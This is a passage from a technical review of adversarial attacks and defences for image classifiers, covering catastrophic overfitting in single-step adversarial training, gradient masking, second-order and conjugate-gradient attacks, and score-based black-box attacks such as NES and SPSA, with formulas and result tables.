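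Tramèr and colleagues proposed adding images perturbed using other, fixed networks to the training data, so that training could not affect the strength of the perturbations. This improved resistance to transfer attacks on ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues objected that PGD could still reliably fool networks trained this way when the attacker had access to their gradients.

### Catastrophic overfitting and its remedies

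The degenerate solution can appear suddenly. In catastrophic overfitting, a network that has been gaining robustness to both FGSM and PGD loses nearly all its robustness to PGD within a few epochs, while its accuracy under FGSM jumps. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) note in *SORA* that accuracy on unaltered images does not fall, and that accuracy under FGSM can even exceed it. A developer who monitored only those two figures would think training was going well.

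Teymourian and colleagues took a network that had overfitted in this way during training with steps of 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255, so a smaller change in the same direction fooled the network more often than a larger one. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has a low loss at the distance where training placed its perturbed images but a high loss at some shorter distances.

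Most remedies make it harder for a network to fit one fixed perturbation. Wong and colleagues (2020) started FGSM from a random point, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done to strengthen the attack, and de Jorge and colleagues (2022) used larger random noise. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) penalised networks whose gradients point in different directions at nearby points. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed three other penalties and reported that the resulting models also resisted multi-step attacks. Zhao and colleagues (2025) set each image's step size according to how closely its random starting noise matched the gradient direction.

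Teymourian and colleagues use a warning signal that costs almost nothing to compute. It is the cosine similarity between the gradient at the random starting point, x′, and the gradient after the training step, x′ + δ:

PertAlign = cos( ∇ₓL(x′), ∇ₓL(x′ + δ) )

If the loss is nearly linear, the two gradients point nearly the same way and PertAlign is close to 1. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD around batch 3,825.

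Their training method, SORA, changes the step size in response to a similar measurement. Let v be the slope of the loss along the step direction after the step, divided by the slope before it, averaged over recent batches. SORA sets the largest step for the next batch to

α* = min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − v) )

where α₀ is a base step size. The formula follows from treating the loss as a quadratic. If the slope halves over a distance α₀, v is 0.5 and the slope should reach zero, at the peak of the loss, after 2α₀. SORA then draws a separate step for each pixel between zero and α*, so the network never sees a single fixed distance. Teymourian and colleagues report that this prevented catastrophic overfitting on every dataset and architecture they tried, with the same settings throughout. Random starts had also seemed to solve the problem in 2020, and the number of later remedies suggests that they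 did not solve it everywhere.

### Whether multi-step training removes the incentive

PGD training should make it much harder for a network to learn gradient masking instead of robustness. A network can defeat FGSM by distorting the gradient only at the original image. PGD starts at random points and takes several steps, so the network would have to distort the gradient nearly everywhere in the perturbation set.

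The results on CIFAR-10 largely support this. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network lost only about four points of accuracy when the attack went from the seven steps used in training to 20. The FGSM-trained network lost all of its 95.1% accuracy when the attack became stronger. Uesato and colleagues could show only that the PGD-trained network's obscurity was above zero, but they put PixelDefend's above 65 points.

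Doubt remains because the objection that Tramèr and colleagues raised does not depend on the number of steps. The weights of a PGD-trained network determine the gradients that PGD follows, just as they do for FGSM. If x_FGSM is replaced with the image that PGD finds, both solutions remain possible in principle. Teymourian and colleagues describe catastrophic overfitting as more prevalent in single-step training, which implies that it also occurs in multi-step training. A network could also mask its gradients on a few images without any visible collapse. The MNIST network's first layer, which discards low pixel values, shows that PGD training can create regions where the gradient is zero.

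PGD training gives good reason to expect little gradient masking within the perturbation set used in training, but doesn't guarantee it. It gives no such reason outside that set, because the training loss does not depend on perturbations there and so does not discourage misleading gradients.

### A hard case: classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, present disrupted gradients as a useful defence. During training, their classifier samples a class, half the time from its own predicted probabilities and half the time uniformly, and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with an ordinarily trained network of the same six-layer design. Neither network was adversarially trained.

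| Attack | Accuracy left, ordinary training | Accuracy left, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 limit 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| First PGD variant in AutoAttack | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| Transfer from the ordinary network, ℓ2 limit 7.0 | – | 8.29% |

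The large advantage appears only under ℓ2 PGD. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarial examples still exist and that their training mainly makes them harder to find. They still call this a robustness mechanism that makes attacks take more effort.

Their own figures put a lower bound on how much of the ℓ2 result is obscurity. A perturbation that changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by at most 16/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 16/255 × √3072, or 3.48. The ℓ2 test at 3.5 therefore allowed every perturbation that the ℓ∞ test at 16/255 allowed. If both tests used the same trained network, its true robust accuracy at the ℓ2 limit of 3.5 is at most the 4.18% measured in the ℓ∞ test, so at least 61 points of the 65.52% measured with ℓ2 PGD are obscurity.

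Part of this gap probably comes from a weak test. The same comparison gives at least 14 points of obscurity for the ordinary network, which has no unusual training to disrupt its gradients. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a deeper network, kept 46.08% accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 7.0, which is large enough to change every value in the image by 32 levels out of 255. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the smoother representations of deep residual networks, but an attack that often gets stuck would also explain it.

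This case does not fit well with definitions that treat masking as a property of the model alone, because the same model's gradients are misleading for one attack and useful for another. During the ℓ2 attack, successive gradients pointed in conflicting directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 compared with 0.8 for the ordinary network. This matches Goodfellow's description of gradients that are too noisy or misdirected. But ℓ∞ PGD, which follows the signs of the model's gradients, finds adversarial examples for most images. The concept of obscurity can describe this difference because it is defined relative to a specific attack.

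Gradient masking and robustness can also occur together. When Zou and colleagues added adversarial training to both methods, the reinforcement-learning version kept 38.49% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, compared with 25.08% for the ordinary version. It also kept more accuracy under Square Attack, 32.41% compared with 19.55%. Masked gradients cannot directly explain that result because Square Attack does not use gradients. But the same model kept 48.63% under ℓ2 PGD at 7.0 and only 8.49% under ℓ∞ PGD at 16/255, so the ℓ2 attack still overstated its robust accuracy by at least 40 points. The experiments used single FGSM steps of 3/255 for adversarial training, so they do not show what reinforcement learning would add to a PGD-trained model.

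## Second-order attacks, which use the curvature of the loss

PGD needs a slope to follow, so it can fail where gradient masking has flattened the loss around an image. Second-order attacks try to use the curvature of the loss, which might still be informative there. Their most dramatic success against PGD-trained models was on MNIST, but judging from the mathematics, curvature probably contributed little to it.

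### The best step when the gradient vanishes

For a small perturbation r, a Taylor expansion approximates the loss as

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, whose entry in row i and column j is how fast the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. PGD uses only the term gᵀr. Where g is zero, that term disappears and the loss changes by ½ rᵀHr.

An eigenvector of H is a vector e that H only scales or flips, so He = λe for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Moving a distance ε along a unit eigenvector changes the loss by ½λε². The perturbation of Euclidean length ε that increases the loss most therefore follows the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, called the top eigenvector, as long as that eigenvalue is positive. Moving in the opposite direction increases the loss by the same amount.

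A loss with two inputs shows how this compares with ordinary gradient ascent:

L = ½(3x₁² − x₂²)

The Hessian has eigenvalue 3 along x₁ and −1 along x₂, so the best direction is along x₁. The gradient is (3x₁, −x₂), which is zero at the origin, so an attacker who starts there and follows the gradient never moves. But PGD usually starts at a random point. Suppose it starts at (0.01, 0.01) with step size 0.1. Each plain gradient step multiplies x₁ by 1.3 and x₂ by 0.9. After ten steps the point is (0.138, 0.0035), and its direction from the origin is within 1.5 degrees of the top eigenvector.

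This happens because each step multiplies the position by the matrix I + 0.1H, where I is the identity matrix. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix is called power iteration, a standard way to find the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. I + 0.1H has the same eigenvectors as H, and its larger eigenvalue, 1.3, corresponds to the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient ascent from a random start therefore finds the top eigenvector without computing the Hessian.

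Using curvature explicitly could still save time. In this example, x₁ takes 18 steps to grow from 0.01 to 1, and it would take 156 steps if the curvature along x₁ were 0.3 instead of 3. But this slow start affects only attacks whose steps shrink with the gradient. It doesn't affect ℓ∞ PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign.

### An attack built from noisy gradients

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argued that PGD training often flattens the loss around natural images, which makes first-order attacks inefficient. They saw this as the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues had described for single-step training, and designed an attack to exploit it:

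1. Assume that the gradient at the image is zero, so the best direction is the top eigenvector of H. Computing it exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of pixels, which is about 480 million for MNIST.
2. Approximate it with power iteration. Draw a random unit vector d and replace it with Hd, rescaled to length 1.
3. Avoid computing H by using the difference between two gradients: Hd ≈ (∇L(x + ξd) − ∇L(x)) / ξ, where ξ is a small distance. Since the attack assumes that ∇L(x) is zero, only ∇L(x + ξd) remains.
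4. Stop after one power iteration. The step direction is then simply the gradient at a randomly displaced point, rescaled to length 1.
5. Reduce the randomness by averaging that gradient over many draws of Gaussian noise.
6. Take a step in the averaged direction, project back into the perturbation set, and repeat.

Step 4 makes the attack very similar to PGD. A PGD run that starts at x + ξd computes the same gradient for its first step, but PGD then steps from the displaced point, while this attack steps from the original point and draws new noise every time.

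Step 5 removes the curvature that the attack was meant to use. For small noise d, ∇L(x + d) ≈ ∇L(x) + Hd. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so d and −d are equally likely and the term Hd averages to zero. In the two-input example, noise of (0.1, 0.1) at the origin gives a gradient of (0.3, −0.1), and the opposite noise gives (−0.3, 0.1). These gradients average to zero, so the average contains no information about the top eigenvector.

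For noise of any size, the average is

E[∇L(x + d)] = ∇E[L(x + d)]

The right-hand side is the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss over noisy copies of that point. If the averaging is exact, the attack is PGD on this smoothed loss, and so a first-order attack. With only a few noise samples, Hd does not fully cancel. Li and colleagues do not report how many samples they used. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also notes a gap between the theory behind this attack and its results.

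Smoothing the loss with random noise can help an attack when curvature gives it no information. Suppose the loss is flat until a pixel reaches 0.2 and then rises with slope 1. At 0.1, both the slope and the curvature are zero. If the attacker adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of the samples land beyond the threshold, so the average slope is 0.16, which shows the attacker which way to move the pixel. This works only if the noise is large enough to reach past the flat region.

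### The Hessian of a piecewise-linear network

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is piecewise linear: it divides the space of images into regions, and within each region its logits are z = Jx + b. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, gives the rate at which each logit changes with each pixel. Let p be the vector of class probabilities and e_y the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

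g = Jᵀ(p − e_y)

Within a region J is constant, so the gradient changes only because the probabilities do. Their derivative with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. The Hessian is therefore

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

If J is zero, the gradient and the Hessian are both zero. Neither PGD nor a second-order attack then has a direction to follow, although adversarial examples may exist in neighbouring regions. An attack that estimates H from gradients at two points can still find a direction if the points are far enough apart to lie in different regions, but it is then sampling the loss surface across regions rather than measuring curvature at a point.

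Curvature helps little even where J is not zero. With two classes, the formula simplifies to H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where p is now the wrong class's probability and w is the gradient of the wrong logit minus that of the correct one. The loss gradient is pw, so the top eigenvector lies along the gradient and gives a second-order attack no new direction. The Hessian doesn't help with numerical saturation either, because it contains the same shrinking factor p as the gradient.

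With ten classes, the loss curves in at most nine independent directions, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. On MNIST, that leaves at least 775 directions with no curvature. Curvature within a region is also never negative, so the loss can bend downwards only where one region meets another.

### The MNIST results

Li and colleagues tested MNIST networks with perturbation limits of 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 4 in ℓ2. Some networks used ordinary PGD training and others used TRADES, a variant that adds a penalty when predictions on unaltered and perturbed images differ. Each network trained on ℓ∞ examples, ℓ2 examples, or both in alternation. The table gives the percentage of test images each network labelled correctly.

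| Attack | PGD training, ℓ∞ | PGD training, ℓ2 | PGD training, both | TRADES, ℓ∞ | TRADES, ℓ2 | TRADES, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 92.8 | 97.0 | 73.2 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 90.4 |
| Li and colleagues' attack, ℓ2 | 0.0 | 96.6 | 18.3 | 3.2 | 81.7 | 84.2 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 92.5 | 0.4 | 82.2 | 95.6 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| Li and colleagues' attack, ℓ∞ | 91.3 | 0.0 | 84.2 | 94.7 | 16.9 | 14.5 |

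The network trained with PGD on ℓ∞ perturbations appeared to withstand ℓ2 perturbations, with 92.8% accuracy under a PGD attack, but the new attack reduced this to 0.0%. The TRADES network's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 3.2%. Within the ℓ∞ limit used in training, the new attack lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on the PGD-trained network and 0.9 on the TRADES network.

Training in a norm did not always prevent a large drop in accuracy under attacks in that norm. The network trained on both kinds of example fell from 73.2% to 18.3% under the ℓ2 attack, and TRADES with ℓ2 training lost ten points. The attack was slightly weaker than PGD in one case, leaving the network with mixed PGD training at 84.2%, compared with 82.2% under PGD.

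An ℓ2 limit of 4 is generous, since it allows an attacker to turn 16 black pixels white. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the ℓ2 attack with a limit of 2, which left the network with 41.04% accuracy. They do not name the network, but their example images at this limit fooled a TRADES model.

They attribute the failures to a degenerate solution and support this with two observations. First, the average gradient during a PGD attack was much smaller on a TRADES network than on an ordinary one, and the new attack reached points where the gradient was larger. Second, the two ℓ2 attacks were about equally effective against a network trained on perturbations from other, fixed networks, which is Tramèr and colleagues' remedy. Its accuracy was 65.3% under PGD and 65.8% under the new attack. Judged by PGD alone, this network would have ranked well below the ℓ∞ PGD-trained one, although it was far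 more robust to the new attack.

These results are good evidence of gradient masking but weak evidence that using curvature helps. The Hessian term largely cancels in the averaging, and the experiments do not compare the attack with PGD on a smoothed loss. Li and colleagues also omit the numbers of steps and restarts, so readers cannot compare the two attacks at equal compute. Each step of the second-order attack needs one gradient per noise sample, and PGD could have used that compute for restarts. The thresholds in the network's first layer, which noise can cross, are a more likely cause of the MNIST failure than curvature.

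Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10. They suggest that its images have too many dimensions for adversarial training to reach even a degenerate solution, but they did not test this.

### Hessian-free Newton steps

Qian and colleagues instead use curvature to look for the point where the quadratic approximation of the loss has zero slope. Setting g + Hδ = 0 gives δ = −H⁻¹g, known as the Newton step, but they write it without the minus sign. For a quadratic loss, −H⁻¹g leads straight to the stationary point, whether that is a peak, a valley or a saddle, while H⁻¹g leads straight away from it. The step as written therefore raises the loss if the loss curves upwards in every direction, but lowers it if the stationary point is a peak.

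Even when the step raises the loss, it may not be the best one. In the two-input example, H⁻¹g at (0.01, 0.01) is (0.01, 0.01), so the attack moves diagonally away from the origin. A perturbation in that direction raises the loss only a third as much as one of the same length along the top eigenvector.

The attack avoids storing or inverting H. It assembles the step from the vectors g, Hg, H²g and so on, which span what mathematicians call a Krylov subspace. Each iteration works as follows:

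1. Compute the gradient g at the current image.
2. Estimate Hg by moving a tiny distance along g, computing the gradient again, and dividing the change by the distance.
3. Multiply by H again in the same way, removing from each new vector whatever it shares with the earlier ones.
4. Continue until the remaining error falls below a chosen threshold, which happens after m products.
5. Find the combination δ of these vectors that makes Hδ closest to g, using a procedure called GMRES.
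6. Add a fraction of δ to the image and clip the result to the perturbation limit.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues' later journal article, *Developing Hessian–Free Second–Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* (2024), justifies using GMRES by saying that the Hessian is non-symmetric. The exact Hessian of a smooth function is symmetric, though a finite-difference estimate may not be.

Each product with H needs another gradient, so one iteration takes about m + 2 gradients. At the thresholds that the 2022 paper recommends, m was between 65 and 117 on CIFAR-10, although the paper says elsewhere that 15 is enough. Four iterations would need between 268 and 476 gradients, or 68 with m at 15. The PGD attack in the comparison needed 20 gradients, one for each of its 20 steps. Qian and colleagues emphasise that their attack converges in fewer than four iterations, but counting iterations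 makes it seem to need less computation than it does.

The reported values of m are also surprisingly large. If the networks are piecewise linear, the exact Krylov subspace for a ten-class problem has at most nine dimensions. The attack needed 65, which suggests that the gradient differences contained something besides curvature at the image, perhaps rounding errors or jumps between linear regions.

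The table gives the accuracy left by each attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. ImageNet-100 is a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and network | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Li and colleagues' attack | Hessian-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained ResNet-18 | 42.86% | 40.59% | 40.32% | 38.19% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained WideResNet | 43.66% | 42.62% | 41.86% | 39.14% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES ResNet-18 | 45.38% | 41.34% | 43.49% | 40.26% |
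| CIFAR-10, TRADES WideResNet | 45.70% | 43.70% | 44.22% | 41.21% |
| ImageNet-100, PGD-trained ResNet-18 | 55.37% | 48.66% | – | 40.31% |
| MNIST, PGD-trained ResNet-18 | 55.89% | 49.10% | 20.20% | 30.85% |

On CIFAR-10, the Hessian-free attack lowered these networks' accuracy four to five points more than PGD did. Extra computation could explain much of that gap, since ordinary restarts also lower accuracy. It is a less convincing explanation for the attack's advantage of 1.1 to 3.5 points over AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and more than eight on ImageNet-100, because AutoAttack itself runs four attacks. If other researchers reproduced the ImageNet-100 result, it would be the best evidence that using curvature helps attacks find adversarial examples within the norm and radius used in training.

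Some other figures in the study are reasons to treat its results with caution. Its PGD-trained MNIST network classified only 86.34% of unaltered digits correctly and fell to 55.89% under PGD at 8/255, whereas the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% at a perturbation limit almost ten times as large. The study also tested SOAR, a defence that trains with a penalty derived from the second-order Taylor expansion. It reports the same accuracies for the SOAR ResNet-18 on MNIST as on CIFAR-10 (87.95% without an attack and 56.06% under PGD), so the figures for at least one dataset are probably a copying error.

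AutoAttack was much stronger than the Hessian-free attack on the CIFAR-10 SOAR network, lowering accuracy to 19.66% compared with 35.45%. It was also stronger on a ResNet-18 that Qian and colleagues had trained on their own second-order examples, lowering accuracy to 45.98% compared with 49.27%. The PGD-trained network kept only 40.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the second-order examples may have been useful for training.

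### Quasi-Newton and conjugate-gradient attacks

An attacker can estimate curvature without computing extra gradients by comparing the gradients from successive steps. Quasi-Newton methods choose an approximate Hessian B so that B(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) = gₖ − gₖ₋₁, where xₖ is the image after k steps and gₖ is its gradient. Attacks of this kind are older than PGD training. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that stores information from only the last few steps.

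The conjugate-gradient method also relies on gradient differences but needs only the previous search direction. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, adapted it into an attack called Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG). With sₖ as the search direction, each step computes

y = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ

β = −⟨gₖ, y⟩ / ⟨sₖ₋₁, y⟩

sₖ = gₖ + β sₖ₋₁

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(sₖ) )

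The brackets ⟨ ⟩ denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the loss is quadratic and the steps are unmodified, this choice of β makes sₖᵀHsₖ₋₁ zero, so moving in the new direction does not undo the progress made in the old one. The step size η starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls, as in Auto-PGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

ACG drops most of the conditions behind that guarantee. It takes the sign of the direction, projects the result and uses the margin loss. On a ReLU network the margin loss is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero inside each linear region and the gradient changes only when the attack crosses a boundary. Yamamura and colleagues sometimes found that y was exactly zero, so they set β to zero to avoid dividing by zero.

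Yamamura and colleagues' comparison with first-order attacks is the fairest of those discussed here, because ACG and Auto-PGD both need one gradient per step. On one CIFAR-10 model, five restarts of 100 steps took 21 minutes 16 seconds with ACG and 22 minutes 6 seconds with Auto-PGD. They ran both attacks with these settings on 64 models from RobustBench, using ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. ACG succeeded on more images than Auto-PGD for 63 of the models. On the other, a CIFAR-100 network, it was 0.21 points behind.

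The gains were consistent but usually small, with a median of 0.44 percentage points across the 42 CIFAR-10 models. For example, a TRADES network's accuracy was 54.32% under Auto-PGD and 53.88% under ACG. The largest gain was 6.10 points, on a network trained with MMA, a method designed to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary. The gain did not exceed 1.18 points on any other model.

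ACG's search was more varied than Auto-PGD's. On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring wrong class, which the margin loss compares with the true class, changed at least once during the search for 42.47% of images under ACG and 1.36% under Auto-PGD. Among the images on which only ACG succeeded, 96.14% ended with a different wrong class from the one Auto-PGD had pursued. An attack that targets every wrong class in turn, such as MultiTargeted, might have found many of the same adversarial examples, but the comparison with Auto-PGD does not test this.

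Two further experiments suggest that variety matters more than curvature. On the MMA network, Yamamura and colleagues used conjugate directions only while the step size was 2ε, then switched to ordinary gradients. This fooled 55.77% of images, the same share as the full attack. The reverse order fooled at most 50.85%. A step of 2ε can carry a pixel from one edge of its permitted range to the other, and a local quadratic approximation is unlikely to hold over that distance. Curvature should therefore be most useful later, when the steps are small.

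In the other experiment, they prevented β from becoming negative, as many standard conjugate-gradient methods do. This removed ACG's advantage over Auto-PGD on two of the three models tested and reduced it to 1.01 points on the MMA network. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) later adjusted ACG's directions and step sizes to change the distance between successive points. The new version was stronger, particularly on ImageNet models with many classes, which they attribute to more varied outputs.

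### Curvature as a guide to training

Teymourian and colleagues designed SORA, which uses curvature to choose the size of its training perturbations, to prevent catastrophic overfitting. It does not attack trained models, so its results do not show whether a second-order attack would find more adversarial examples than PGD with the same amount of compute.

SORA needs very little curvature information, because its slope ratio is one number per batch instead of a matrix. The ratio comes from two gradients. The first is already needed to perturb the images, and the second adds almost no computation when the developer updates the weights. SORA uses the result on the next batch, on the assumption that the weights and images are similar enough for the step size to remain suitable.

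SORA's benefit depends strongly on the dataset. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a network trained with SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network trained with N-FGSM, a first-order method that also takes a single step but adds more noise, kept only 1.90%. On ImageNet-100 the figures were much closer, at 18.56% and 15.52%. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the curvature-based step size on PathMNIST, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random variation in step size barely changed accuracy.

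On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step for all but the first few batches of training. Teymourian and colleagues infer that the loss was close enough to linear that shorter steps were unnecessary. The Hessian formula for ReLU networks offers another reason. SORA shortens a step only when the slope of the loss falls along it. Within a region where the network is linear, the loss never bends downwards, so its slope cannot fall along an upward step. SORA can therefore shorten a step only if the step crosses between regions.

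### Why low curvature leaves little to gain

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, found that adversarial training lowers the curvature of the loss around an image, making it behave more like a linear function, and that penalising curvature during training makes a network more robust. Single-step adversarial training instead raised the curvature in the ImageNet classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

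The Taylor expansion shows what this means for an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε. A step of length ε along the gradient raises the quadratic approximation of the loss by

ε‖g‖ + ½ε² ĝᵀHĝ

where ĝ is the gradient rescaled to length 1. No perturbation within the limit can raise it by more than ε‖g‖ + ½ε²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H and is positive. The most that curvature information could add is therefore

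½ε²(λ − ĝᵀHĝ)

Suppose ‖g‖ is 1, ε is 0.5 and the curvature along the gradient is zero. If λ is 4, following the gradient raises the loss by 0.5, and using curvature could add at most another 0.5. If adversarial training lowers λ to 0.2, using curvature can add at most 0.025. An attack gains nothing from using curvature when the gradient already points along the top eigenvector, as it does in a two-class ReLU network.

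Qian and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They argue that adversarial training makes the loss more regular, so their quadratic approximation becomes more accurate and their attack comes closer to optimal. But the linear approximation that PGD uses also becomes more accurate, so even a near-optimal second-order attack can gain almost nothing over PGD, which takes less computation.

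Neither a small gradient nor low curvature at an image proves that a classifier is robust there. Proofs of robustness that rely on curvature, such as those in *Second-Order Provable Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020), need a bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues throughout a region. Similarly, an attacker who starts on a plateau in the loss can't detect a distant rise from derivatives of any order at that point, and has to evaluate the model farther away.

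## Attacks that query class scores instead of gradients

A score-based attack uses the scores the classifier returns for each class, and it can compare them at points some distance from the image. Most of these attacks compute a margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and try to push it below zero, where the predicted label changes.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) groups the attacks by how they use the margin. Some estimate the margin's gradient from differences in the scores and follow that estimate much as PGD follows the true gradient. Others try one change after another and keep those that lower the margin.

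### Estimating the gradient from score differences

The simplest estimate treats each pixel value separately. Let f be the margin and eᵢ the vector that is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. The slope along pixel value i is approximately

( f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ) ) / 2h

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, adjusts the image a few pixel values at a time using slopes estimated this way. Each slope takes two queries, so estimating the full gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers.

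Natural evolution strategies (NES) move every pixel at once. The attacker draws m random directions uᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and computes

ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ [ ( f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x) ) / μ ] uᵢ

The estimate moves towards directions that raise the margin and away from those that lower it. Javeri and colleagues point out that the attacker in effect sees a smoothed margin, averaged over Gaussian noise around the image. The attack that Li and colleagues presented as second-order also follows a smoothed loss, but needs the model's gradients at the noisy points, whereas NES needs only scores.

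Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is a similar method from 1992, which Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack on image classifiers:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Draw n random vectors vᵢ, each with entries of +1 or −1.
3. For each vector, query the model at x + δvᵢ and x − δvᵢ.
4. Compute gᵢ = ( f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ) ) vᵢ / 2δ.
5. Average the n results and step in the opposite direction, to lower the margin. The Adam optimiser sets the size of the step.
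6. Project back into the perturbation set and repeat until the margin is well below zero or the attack has taken 100 steps.

To see why this works, suppose that f is linear with gradient g. Then gᵢ = (g · vᵢ)vᵢ, and its entry for any one pixel is that pixel's true slope plus every other pixel's slope with a random sign. The random terms average to zero over many draws. For an image with d pixel values, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about

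1 / √(1 + d/n)

Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 draws per step, which gives a similarity between the estimated and true gradients of about 0.85 for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.23 for a 224-by-224 ImageNet image. The ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values, so an attacker needs 49 times as many draws to estimate its gradient equally accurately.

As written, the algorithm uses 16,384 queries per step for 8,192 draws, or about 1.6 million over 100 steps. Many runs ended in fewer than ten steps, but PGD needs only one gradient per step. Uesato and colleagues chose these settings to make the attack reliable and did not try to save queries.

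They also compared the three methods on 100 ImageNet images, using an undefended ResNet-50 with 75% accuracy and an ℓ∞ limit of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. Each attack ran for up to 300 steps. The table gives the model's accuracy after each attack.

| Difference estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

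SPSA and NES were almost equally effective. ZOO was much slower, although the comparison left out the shortcuts its designers used on ImageNet. With 256 draws, the SPSA estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the true gradient, yet the attack lowered accuracy from 75% to 29%. A very rough direction is enough to fool an undefended network. Fooling a PGD-trained network probably takes a more accurate estimate, because it has fewer adversarial examples within the perturbation limit.

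### Why a finite step can see past a flat region

Consider a defence that rounds every pixel down to the nearest tenth:

h(x) = ⌊10x⌋ / 10

Like Goodfellow's 255-level staircase, this function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. At x = 0.42, a two-sided difference of width 0.1 compares the values at 0.47 and 0.37:

( h(0.47) − h(0.37) ) / 0.1 = (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 1

That is the slope the pixel would have without rounding. The result is the same almost everywhere on the staircase, because an interval of length 0.1 contains one jump of height 0.1.

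A narrower difference is less reliable. With a width of 0.02, the interval contains a jump only a fifth of the time. The estimated slope is 5 when it does and 0 otherwise, so only averaging over many starting points gives the correct value of 1.

A finite step therefore helps only if it is wide enough to cross the flat region. Uesato and colleagues set δ to 0.01. If pixels run from 0 to 1, their two queries are 0.02 apart, or about five brightness levels in an 8-bit image. That easily crosses the steps of Goodfellow's staircase, but it would not cross a plateau from 0 to 0.2, the kind that thresholds in an MNIST network's first layer can create. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) accordingly lists finite-difference attacks among those that gradient masking can defeat.

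Finite steps also don't overcome numerical saturation when the model returns probabilities. If a perturbation narrows the logit gap between the correct class and a wrong one from 110 to 105, a 32-bit model still returns exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the wrong one, so the estimated slope is zero. An attacker who can read the logits avoids this problem.

### SPSA against defended models

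Uesato and colleagues used SPSA against defences that left them without a usable gradient. It reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend to about 10% and that of Guo and colleagues' defence to 0%. They tested a version of Guo and colleagues' defence that compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its accuracy had been higher against a transfer attack, which computed perturbations on the same network without the compression, whereas SPSA queried the network and the compression step together.

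The strongest attack in PixelDefend's original evaluation was also a transfer attack. Each SPSA query had to run PixelDefend's slow repair procedure, so Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the other defences. They regard this slowness as itself a form of obscurity, since a longer search might find more adversarial examples.

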